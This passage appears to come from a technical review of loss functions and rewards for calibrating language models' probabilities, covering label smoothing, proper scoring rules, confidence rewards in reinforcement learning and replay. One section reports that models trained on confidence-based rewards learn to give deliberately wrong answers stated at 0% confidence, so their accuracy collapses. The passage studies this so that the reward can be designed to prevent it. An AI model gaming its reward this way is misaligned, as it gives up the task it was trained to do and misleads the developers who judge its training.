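Accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. The models trained without smoothing used the ordinary log loss and no reinforcement learning, yet some were badly overconfident, and changing only the training instructions moved Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.038 to 0.113. A low log loss on instructions does not guarantee calibration on exam questions, because the two kinds of text differ.

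Smoothing helped less in the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the combination of a large vocabulary and a small internal state, which limits how concentrated the models' probabilities can become, and so how much they can gain from a penalty on confidence.

They smooth over the whole vocabulary, so at the optimum the bias appears in the raw probabilities but nearly vanishes from the normalised ones. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the uniform part adds only 0.0000004 to each token's target. If "yes" and "no" have true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the best smoothed forecasts are 0.63 and 0.27, with the other 0.10 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Dividing each forecast by their sum, 0.90, recovers 0.7 and 0.3 almost exactly.

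In their work on familiar facts, Wang and colleagues add smoothing or a similar penalty only to examples on which the model's loss is already low. Across seven tasks, this reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Developers who have held-out data for temperature scaling may not need smoothing. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that smoothing appeared to help image classifiers, but that the classifiers trained without smoothing were the best calibrated after temperature scaling.

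### Which failures answer selection shares

The softmax form of answer selection is a log score over the listed answers, so much of this analysis also applies to it. Błasiok and colleagues' theorem applies directly to the normalised probability when a question has two options. Memorisation still harms calibration, because the training loss on a single fixed label reaches zero only when the normalised probability of that label reaches 1. Familiar facts, unrepresentative training questions and later reinforcement learning can also cause the same problems as before.

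One kind of overfitting raises the full log loss but not the normalised loss. Suppose further training lowers the probability of a right answer from 0.10 to 0.02 and that of the only other listed answer from 0.05 to 0.002. The full log loss rises from 2.30 to 3.91, but the normalised loss falls from 0.41 to 0.10. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the results of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same text for 64 epochs. The model's multiple-choice accuracy kept improving after its validation loss had started to rise, because accuracy depends on the difference between the options' losses. A developer who trains on the normalised loss should therefore use that loss on held-out questions to decide when to stop.

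Like label smoothing, the margin loss does not push forecasts all the way to certainty, and both can lower the ECE of an overconfident model even though they are improper. Label smoothing preserves more information, because the forecast that minimises it still rises with the true probability, while the forecast that minimises the margin loss depends only on which answer is more likely.

Answer selection also avoids the difficulty with predicting one's own answer, as long as the answer is a single letter. The model then gives its whole distribution over the answers at the first token. If it reasons before choosing, the difficulty returns, because the letter's probability depends on the reasoning the model happened to write. Suppose six of ten reasoning samples lead to A and four lead to B, and the model gives the chosen letter a probability of 0.99 each time. In any single sample the model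 appears nearly certain, although its overall probability of answering A is only about 0.6.

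## Brier, spherical and other scores in place of the log score

The log score is one of many strictly proper scores, so developers could fine-tune on the Brier score or another one instead. The scores differ in how much of the forecast they use and in how strongly they correct each kind of mistake.

### Only the log score is local

A score is local if it depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. The log score is local. The Brier score is not, because it also includes the squared probability of every outcome that did not happen. The spherical score isn't local either. It divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the whole list of probabilities, treated as a vector:

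$$S(p, y) = \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$$

Suppose two forecasts both give the right answer a probability of 0.5 but distribute the rest differently. A higher spherical score is better.

| Remaining probability | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on one wrong answer | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 on each of ten wrong answers | 0.693 | 0.275 | 0.95 |

With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper score that is local, apart from rescaling it or adding constants. Suppose a local score equals $f(p_k)$ when the forecast is $p$ and outcome $k$ happens. If the expected score under the true distribution $q$ is highest at $p = q$, moving a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise it, so $q_k f'(q_k) = q_j f'(q_j)$ for every pair of outcomes. With at least three outcomes, $q_j$ and $q_k$ can vary independently, so $q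 f'(q)$ must be a constant $c$, and $f(q) = c \log q$ plus a constant. With only two outcomes, each probability determines the other, so $q f'(q)$ need not be constant.

The log score can be computed for whole texts because it is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of the text that occurred. Computing the Brier score would require the probability of every possible text, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ different ten-token strings. Answer selection avoids this problem because a Brier score over four listed answers has only four terms.

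### Brier and spherical losses, token by token

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid the problem by scoring each token separately. The softmax gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so they compute a Brier or spherical score at each position and add up the scores. The total is still strictly proper because its expected value is best only if every next-token distribution is right, which makes their product the true distribution over texts.

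Among translation and summarisation models trained from scratch, those using the log score learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, followed by those using the spherical score and then the Brier score. The order changed when models already trained on the log score finished their training on one of the others. On English-to-German translation, BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with the Brier score and 28.07 with the spherical score.

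The gains were larger when the Brier and spherical scores replaced the log loss in the instruction tuning of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, average BLEU over four translation directions rose from 17.6 to 20.9 with the Brier score and to 21.0 with the spherical score. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it rose from 20.7 to 22.4 with the Brier score and to 22.1 with the spherical score.

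These results concern text quality, and Shao and colleagues did not measure calibration. They tracked all three scores while fine-tuning the English-to-German model, and the log score dropped significantly even as BLEU improved. The model was translating better while giving less probability to the reference translations, so a higher BLEU score is not evidence of better forecasts.

### Gradients on confident mistakes

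For a yes-or-no event with forecast $p$ and outcome $y$, the gradient on the logit is $p - y$ for the log loss and $2p(1-p)(p - y)$ for the Brier score. The extra factor $2p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the forecast is close to 0 or 1, so training on the Brier score then moves the logit only weakly toward the outcome that happened.

| Probability given to what happened | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
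| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.354 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.162 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The log loss makes the largest corrections to the worst mistakes. The Brier and spherical scores penalise these mistakes heavily but barely change the correct token's logit, because the softmax is almost flat when that token's probability is near zero. A higher learning rate would strengthen every correction without changing this pattern. The pattern may also explain why training from scratch with these two scores starts slowly, since a new model gives almost every correct token a tiny probability. Shao and colleagues suggest that the log score's larger early gradients help, although they took their training settings from earlier work that used the log score.

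The difference matters for rare events. If a model forecasts 1% for events that happen 5% of the time, the average gradient is 0.04 under the log loss and 0.0008 under the Brier score. Both gradients move the forecast towards 5%, but the Brier score's is 50 times weaker. But a wrong label does less damage under the Brier score. If a model rightly gives an outcome a probability of 0.001 and the data wrongly record that it happened, the log loss gradient towards the error is almost at its maximum.

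### Training on the plain probability of the right token

A simpler loss is $1 - p_y$, the penalty from the first section under which a forecaster did better by reporting 100% instead of 70%. Its expected value, $1 - \sum_k q_k p_k$, is linear in the forecast, so the minimum puts all the probability on the most likely answer, even if that answer is only slightly more likely than the next. The margin loss is also improper, but it stops rewarding a larger lead once the lead reaches a fixed size.

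Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same optimum. If a model samples an answer and gets a reward of 1 for a right one and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is the probability it gives to the right answer. As *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a typed decision model, puts it, such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". A small change makes the reward proper. Let $c_k$ be 1 if answer $k$ is right and 0 if not. When the model samples answer $k$, the reward becomes $c_k$ minus the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to that answer. Since $p_k \nabla \log p_k$ equals $\nabla p_k$, the average update over all the answers the model might sample is

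$$\sum_k (c_k - p_k)\,\nabla p_k$$

The gradient of the Brier score, $\sum_k (p_k - c_k)^2$, is −2 times this sum, so the update lowers the Brier score half as strongly as direct training does. In three training runs, *SanSi* reports ECEs of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with this reward, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with supervised training, at similar accuracy. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends scoring the probabilities directly when the right answer is known, because this has the same optimum without sampling noise. The reward is useful when a developer learns only whether the chosen answer was right.

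Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested when the plain probability works better than the log loss for fine-tuning. They place both in one family:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the loss becomes $-\log p$, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is $1 - p$. All losses in the family are local, so only the log loss can be strictly proper when there are three or more outcomes. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the best forecast is proportional to $q_k^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, which is the true distribution $q$ at a temperature of $1 - \alpha$.

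| α | Best forecast for an answer that is right 70% of the time, with one alternative |
|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 |
| 1 or more | 1 |

In principle, temperature scaling could undo the distortion when $\alpha$ is below 1. If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, the 0.7 can't be recovered from the optimal forecast.

The experiments compared domains that are very familiar to models with domains that are barely familiar. The measure of familiarity was the average probability a model gave to the tokens of the training answers before fine-tuning. In the table's puzzles, the model has to read text drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

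| Domain and model | Familiarity | Score with −log p | Score with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | about 0.5 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

Training on the plain probability worked better where the model was already strong, and training on the log loss worked better where it was weak. In medicine, neither was consistently ahead across four models. The plain probability failed on puzzles because its gradient is small when the right token's probability $p$ is low. The gradient with respect to that token's logit is $p(1 - p)$, compared with $1 - p$ for the log loss, so at $p = 0.01$ it is 0.0099 instead of 0.99.

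In mathematics, the log loss's weakness seems to come from tokens to which the model assigns a low probability. When Li and colleagues kept the log loss but ignored every token with a probability below 0.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.2%, slightly more than when it was trained on the plain probability. A worked solution contains many arbitrary choices of wording, and a strong model may gain little from copying wording it was unlikely to produce.

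In forecasting, however, calibration depends on learning enough from the unlikely outcomes. Suppose a model forecasts "yes" at 0.9 on ten similar questions, and nine end in "yes". Under the log loss, the upward and downward pushes cancel, as in the earlier example with ten prompts. Under the plain probability, each push is 0.09, so the nine upward pushes outweigh the one downward push and the forecast keeps rising. Li and colleagues measured task performance, not calibration, so their results give no reason to use the plain probability for forecasts.

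### Scoring a number the model writes

The losses so far score the probability a model gives to the tokens of an answer. A model can also write "Confidence: 70%" after its answer, and a developer can score 0.7 as the forecast. The probability of the token "70" is then just the chance that the model writes that number.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train this number with what they call the tokenised Brier score. The model first answers the question. They then take its probabilities for the tokens 0 to 100, normalise them over those tokens, and average the squared error of each possible number. If $r_i$ is the probability of writing $i$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

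$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{100} r_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

If the answer is right with probability $\eta$ and the model writes the number $i$ with probability $r_i$, the expected loss is $\sum_i r_i (\eta - i/100)^2 + \eta(1 - \eta)$. This loss is linear in $r$, so the model minimizes it by putting all the probability on the number closest to $\eta$. Linearity made the plain probability improper as a score, but it does no harm here because the forecast is the number the model writes. If an answer is right 60% of the time, a model that always writes 60 has an expected loss of 0.24. A model that writes 100 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest has an expected loss of 0.48, although its average number is also 60.

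They trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. The averages below also include four datasets outside the training data.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before → after | Average ECE, before → after | Average AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
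| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

The confidence numbers became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the improvement was uneven. Qwen remained badly overconfident on the dataset it had trained on, and its ECE on GSM8K hardly changed (0.131 before training and 0.130 after). The method also worked on another model's answers. A Llama model trained to judge GPT-4o's responses had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. None of the main comparisons uses a log score over the same confidence tokens, so the results are stronger evidence for training on a proper score than for choosing the Brier score in particular.

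### Rewarding accuracy and honest confidence together

When a model reasons before it answers, developers usually train its stated confidence by reinforcement learning. They sample several responses to a question, score each one, and make the better-scoring responses more likely. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses as its reward the log score of the stated confidence $\hat{p}$, which is $\log \hat{p}$ if the answer is right and $\log(1 - \hat{p})$ if it is wrong.

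This reward is proper for the confidence, but it has the loophole that appeared with *Confidence Bench*, since a model can give a deliberately wrong answer and state 0%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a reward for being right:

$$R = c - (\hat{p} - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best confidence is still the true chance $p$ of being right, and it gives an expected reward of $p - p(1 - p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the log score, the expected reward does not always rise with $p$.

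| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score only | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

In the last column, a certain mistake with 0% confidence earns more than an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed that models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on four datasets. When the reward was the Brier or log score alone, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, accuracy fell from 53% to almost zero on the easier problems of one mathematics dataset, but only from 95% to 94% on the easier problems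 of another. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, it fell from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones. The relative loss was larger on the hard questions, where an honest attempt brings less reward.

The weight of the confidence term determines whether a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier term is safe up to a weight of 1. At a weight of 2, a deliberate mistake earns more than an honest attempt whenever the attempt has less than a one in two chance of being right. No weight makes the log score completely safe, because the score has no lower limit. However, at a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, a deliberate mistake earns more only if the attempt has less than about a 1 in 75 chance of being right. With this weight, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained on correctness alone.

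*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same Brier-based reward by considering a user who accepts an answer only if the stated confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. The user gains $1 - t$ from accepting a right answer and loses $t$ from accepting a wrong one. Averaging the user's payoff over all thresholds between 0 and 1 gives half of Damani and colleagues' reward.

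Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with and without the Brier term. They also used the log loss to train a separate model to judge the answers of the version trained only on correctness.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Brier | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Correctness only, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
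| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.17 |

On HotpotQA, the first model's ECE and Brier score are what it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time. The Brier term corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy, but the Brier score of 0.21 is only modestly better than the 0.235 the model would get by always stating 62% confidence. The judge trained on the log loss did about as well and had the better Brier score in mathematics, but it requires a second model. On six datasets unlike HotpotQA, the combined reward reduced the average ECE from 0.46 to 0.21. That is still a large error, and on unfamiliar questions the model's confidences in contradictory answers often added up to more than 1.

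### Five proper scores as rewards for forecasting

The loophole disappears when the model forecasts an event instead of judging its own answer, because the model cannot choose what happens. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used this setting to compare five strictly proper scores in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They built 7,076 yes-or-no questions for training and 965 for testing from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B read news summaries from before the forecast date, reasoned, and wrote a probability. For each training question, they sampled eight responses and compared each one's reward with the group's average.

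Besides the log, Brier and spherical scores, they used two from the beta family, which lets the designer choose where on the probability scale errors count most. For a yes-or-no event with outcome $y$, the derivative of any smooth proper score with respect to the forecast $p$ is $(y - p)\,w(p)$, where $w$ is a weight. The weight is constant for the Brier score and $1/(p(1-p))$ for the log score, so the log score gives the most weight to forecasts near 0 and 1. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities. Beta(8,8) emphasises forecasts near 0.5, and its weight is about 1,300 times larger at 0.5 than at 0.1.

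| Reward | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the Brier score and ECE. For comparison, always forecasting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst, which makes sense because most of the events are unlikely and the reward hardly distinguishes a forecast of 5% from one of 10%.

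The table comes from one training run per reward, so Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. Across these runs, the log reward had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066) and the same average AUROC. The Brier scores of individual runs overlapped, so the Brier reward's small lead on that score in the table was probably due to chance. The difference in log loss was clearer, since the worst log-reward run (0.5184) did better than the best Brier-reward run (0.5195).

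In these runs, Turtel and colleagues used a log score with all probabilities clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limits the worst reward to about −6.9. With two outcomes, honest forecasts remain optimal, but all forecasts below 0.001 earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to distinguish a risk of 1 in 2,000 from 1 in a million.

With more outcomes, a floor can reward dishonesty, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AlphaBet*. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.398 and 0.002, and the score counts any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. If a forecaster reports 0 for the third outcome and shares its probability between the others, the cases where the third outcome happens lower the expected score by 0.0014, but the cases where it does not happen raise it by 0.0020.

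A more serious distortion can come from the training algorithm. Standard GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose a model's forecasts vary slightly around 0.8, which is also the true probability. Under the Brier score, their rewards vary four times as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens, so dividing by the standard deviation makes each failure count a quarter as much. This changes the target odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, which pulls an accurate forecast of 0.8 towards 0.94. The result is the same for the log score. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with and without this division. The division made both the Brier and log scores worse, mainly through poorer calibration, and left accuracy about the same. Turtel and colleagues had left it out, so it does not affect their comparison.

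## Combining the calibration loss with a language-modelling loss

Fine-tuning on short answers alone can make a model worse at other tasks, whichever score the developer uses. Researchers call this forgetting, and Baldelli and colleagues saw it in arithmetic. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), Prashant, Zhu and colleagues used the ordinary log loss to teach Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about these authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but its average score on four general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points, and its MMLU score fell by 19.6 points. Fine-tuning can also make calibration worse. *CapTrack* (2026) tests for changes in a model's behaviour and reliability as well as its knowledge, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) lists calibration among the properties that drifted in those tests.

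Answer selection has a further weakness, because it only compares the listed answers and never rewards fluent text. With longer answers, it even raises the probability of unlisted text that begins like a wrong answer, such as "Los Alamos" in the earlier example. Developers can counter both problems by adding a language-modelling term:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{LM}}$$

The task term can be any of the losses described so far. The language-modelling term is the log loss on ordinary text, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

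### What the mixture does to the probabilities

Suppose both terms are log scores on the same prompts, but their training answers follow different distributions, $p$ for the task and $r$ for the other text. If $\pi$ is the model's distribution, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log \pi_k - \lambda \sum_k r_k \log \pi_k = -(1+\lambda)\sum_k \frac{p_k + \lambda r_k}{1+\lambda}\,\log \pi_k$$

The right-hand side is a single log loss, multiplied by a constant, with a mixture of the two distributions as its target. Since the log score is strictly proper, the optimum is that mixture:

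$$\pi = \frac{p + \lambda r}{1 + \lambda}$$

For example, home teams might win 70% of a certain kind of match, while the ordinary text includes fans' predictions on the same prompts, and 90% of those predictions name the home team. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the forecast that minimises the combined loss is (0.7 + 0.45)/1.5 = 0.767. Its expected log loss on real matches is 0.623, compared with 0.611 for a calibrated forecast of 0.7. With $\lambda = 10$, the forecast would be 0.88 and the log loss 0.729.

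When the two terms use different prompts, no forecast has to satisfy both. A flexible enough model can give 0.7 on the match questions and still reproduce the distribution of ordinary text elsewhere, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Any conflict between the terms then comes only from their shared parameters.

How much the two losses compete depends on the model's spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned small English models on Spanish, with a penalty for changes in their predictions on earlier text. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter got worse at English whenever it improved at Spanish. A few thousand forecasting questions contain far less information than a language, so capacity is probably a smaller problem for calibration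 training.

The effective weight on the language-modelling loss can differ greatly from the $\lambda$ in the formula. If a program averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, and the batch contains a one-token answer and 499 tokens of ordinary text, the answer gets 1/500 of the weight. This is equivalent to setting $\lambda = 499$ with a language-modelling term averaged per token. Developers can avoid this by averaging the two terms separately before adding them.

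### Three losses added together

T-Few, a method for training on a few dozen examples, adds three losses without any weights. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, built it on T0, a version of T5 fine-tuned on many tasks. Suppose the right answer $y$ has $T$ tokens, and each of the $N$ wrong answers $\hat{y}^{(n)}$ has $T_n$. The losses are

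$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\frac{\sum_n \sum_t \log\bigl(1 - \pi(\hat{y}^{(n)}_t \mid x, \hat{y}^{(n)}_{<t})\bigr)}{\sum_n T_n}$$

$$L_{\text{LN}} = -\log \frac{e^{\beta(y)}}{e^{\beta(y)} + \sum_n e^{\beta(\hat{y}^{(n)})}}$$

Here $\beta$ is an answer's average log probability per token. The first loss is the log loss on the right answer, the second is an unlikelihood loss on the wrong answers, and the third is answer selection with length normalisation, which stops short answers from ranking first merely because their probabilities are products of fewer terms. In T-Few the language-modelling term covers only the right answer, so it trains the model to write that answer but does not protect its other abilities.

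Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T0 on nine datasets, with 20 to 70 examples each. Adding the selection loss raised the median accuracy from 60.7% to 62.71%, and adding the unlikelihood loss as well raised it to 63.3%. For the 11-billion-parameter version, they also pre-trained a small set of added parameters. Removing both added losses from this version lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, but removing that pre-training as well lowered it by only 2.5 points in total, so the size of the benefit from the added losses is uncertain. They did not measure calibration.

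If every answer is a single token, the sum is still a proper score. In that case, the first two losses add up to

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigl[-\log \pi_y - \sum_{k \ne y}\log(1 - \pi_k)\Bigr] + \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{N}\Bigr)\bigl[-\log \pi_y\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the ADAPET loss and the second is the full log loss. When the right answer is always on the list, both losses have their only minimum at the true probabilities, and the selection loss is also lowest there. Here are the expected losses for two answers with true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

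| Model's probabilities | Log loss | Unlikelihood | Selection | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 1.833 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.639 | 0.639 | 0.639 | 1.917 |
| 0.35, 0.15 | 1.304 | 0.243 | 0.611 | 2.158 |

The last row shows why the unlikelihood loss cannot be used alone. This loss falls whenever the model moves probability off the list, and only the log loss keeps the model from doing that.

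### What goes wrong with longer answers

With length normalisation, $e^{\beta}$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, so $L_{\text{LN}}$ is a log score of each answer's share of the sum of these means, rather than of the answer's probability. Suppose the model puts all its probability on two answers, one with one token and the other with two, and each is right half the time. The table shows the probabilities that minimise each of three losses.

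| Loss | Short answer | Long answer | Short answer's share of the geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, summed over tokens | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Log loss, averaged over tokens | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Length-normalised selection | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

Only the log loss summed over tokens gives the right probabilities for the strings. The selection loss gives the right shares, so a developer who trained on it alone could use the shares as forecasts. T-Few adds the log loss averaged over tokens, which has a different optimum, so after training on both losses, neither the string probabilities nor the shares are reliable.

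The problem remains when the answers have equal length. If two answers each have two tokens and are right with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the selection loss is lowest when their string probabilities are in the ratio 0.7² to 0.3², or about 0.84 to 0.16. In effect, length normalisation applies a temperature equal to the number of tokens, so minimising the loss makes the string probabilities more extreme.

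The unlikelihood loss causes a different error when right and wrong answers share tokens. Suppose the options are "New York" and "New Orleans". The answer always begins with "New", so its true probability is 1. But whichever city is right, the log loss raises the probability $u$ of "New" and the unlikelihood loss lowers it, because the wrong answer begins with the same token. The terms that depend on $u$ are

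$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log u - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - u)$$

This is lowest at $u = 0.5$, so the best model under the combined loss would put half its probability on text that begins with some other word. The selection loss does not correct this, because both answers have two tokens and the factor they share cancels. An end marker that follows every answer has a similar effect if the developer scores it.

The original unlikelihood loss avoids this conflict. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed it to stop models from repeating themselves. It penalises words that have already appeared in the text, except the true next word. A developer could likewise apply T-Few's penalty only from the token where a wrong answer diverges from the right one. Using one-token labels would be simpler, as would summing the log loss over tokens and leaving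 out the other two terms.

Welleck and colleagues also note that if a penalised token has a probability above 0.5 and the two losses have equal weight, a training step raises the logits of all other tokens, including those that are not the right answer. For instance, if a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6, the right answer 0.3 and unlisted tokens a total of 0.1, the step lowers the wrong answer's logit but slightly raises those of the unlisted tokens. The full log loss alone would lower the unlisted tokens' logits.

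### Auxiliary language modelling in GPT-1 and PET

OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, already used a combined loss. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues added an output layer for each task's labels and also trained the model to predict the text of the task's inputs, weighting this second loss by $\lambda = 0.5$. They write that the second loss improved generalisation and sped up training, but the average score over eight tasks was 74.7 with it and 75.0 without it.

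The term helped on four of the eight tasks: three that test whether one text follows from another, and one that tests whether two questions are duplicates. Radford and colleagues suggest that it helps only on larger datasets. But one of the four tasks, RTE, has only 2,490 examples, and the term raised its score from 54.4 to 56.0.

PET's results suggest that dataset size has the opposite effect. Schick and Schütze added language modelling to prevent forgetting when they had very few labelled examples. They found it extremely valuable with 10 examples, but with more it mattered less and sometimes hurt performance. It helped consistently only on MNLI, which also tests whether one text follows from another.

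PET uses a weight of 0.9999 for the label loss and 0.0001 for the language-modelling loss, because the language-modelling loss is typically much larger. The language-modelling weight $\lambda$ differs by a factor of 5,000 between PET and GPT-1, yet both worked reasonably well. This suggests that developers should choose the weight for each setup instead of copying it. ADAPET's label conditioning is a related auxiliary task.

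### Replaying earlier text

GPT-1 and PET took the text for the extra term from the task itself. To protect general abilities, recent work more often mixes in text like that used in pretraining, which is called replay. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, describe it as a combined loss. If a share $s$ of the training examples comes from the pretraining data, the expected loss is

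$$(1 - s)\,L_{\text{task}} + s\,L_{\text{LM}}$$

This has the same optimum as the first formula with $\lambda = s/(1-s)$. In 1,500 runs on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, Bethune and colleagues found that a share of 1%, or $\lambda \approx 0.01$, was enough to prevent most of the rise in loss on the pretraining data and had little effect on the loss on the new data.

Replay can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens from a new domain, such as mathematics or code. With the best amount of replay, the held-out log loss fell as far as it would have with up to 1.87 times as much new data. When they fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and answers to questions in Basque by 2%. The first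 result is relevant to forecasting because log loss is a proper score, although here it was measured on whole texts and not on the outcomes of events.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a model kept much of its earlier knowledge when replay made up only 10% of the data. It also concludes that replay amplifies confidence, so developers who use it should measure calibration as well as knowledge.

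Pretraining data is often secret, so developers may need a substitute. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tried two kinds of replay text, public data from another model's training set and text that Llama generated from only a start-of-text token. They also compared two losses on the replay text, the ordinary next-token loss and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions to the fine-tuned model's.

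With the KL loss, replaying either public text or text the model wrote itself almost eliminated forgetting. With the next-token loss, replaying public text caused more forgetting than no replay. Judging by the formula for the mixture, this is probably because the next-token loss trains the model towards the distribution of the public text, which the model had not learned before, while the KL loss trains it towards its own earlier predictions. On text the model wrote itself, the two losses differ only in noise, as hard and soft targets do.

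Xie and colleagues relied on a similar effect when they trained on the model's own solutions to GSM8K problems. But training a model to reproduce its earlier predictions also preserves its errors. If the replay text contains forecasting questions and the original model was overconfident, the two loss terms will conflict, as in the example with 0.7 and 0.9. Developers can avoid this by keeping such questions out of the replay text.

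### Penalising drift

Another way to limit forgetting is to penalise changes in the model's output on the new task's own prompts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}})$$

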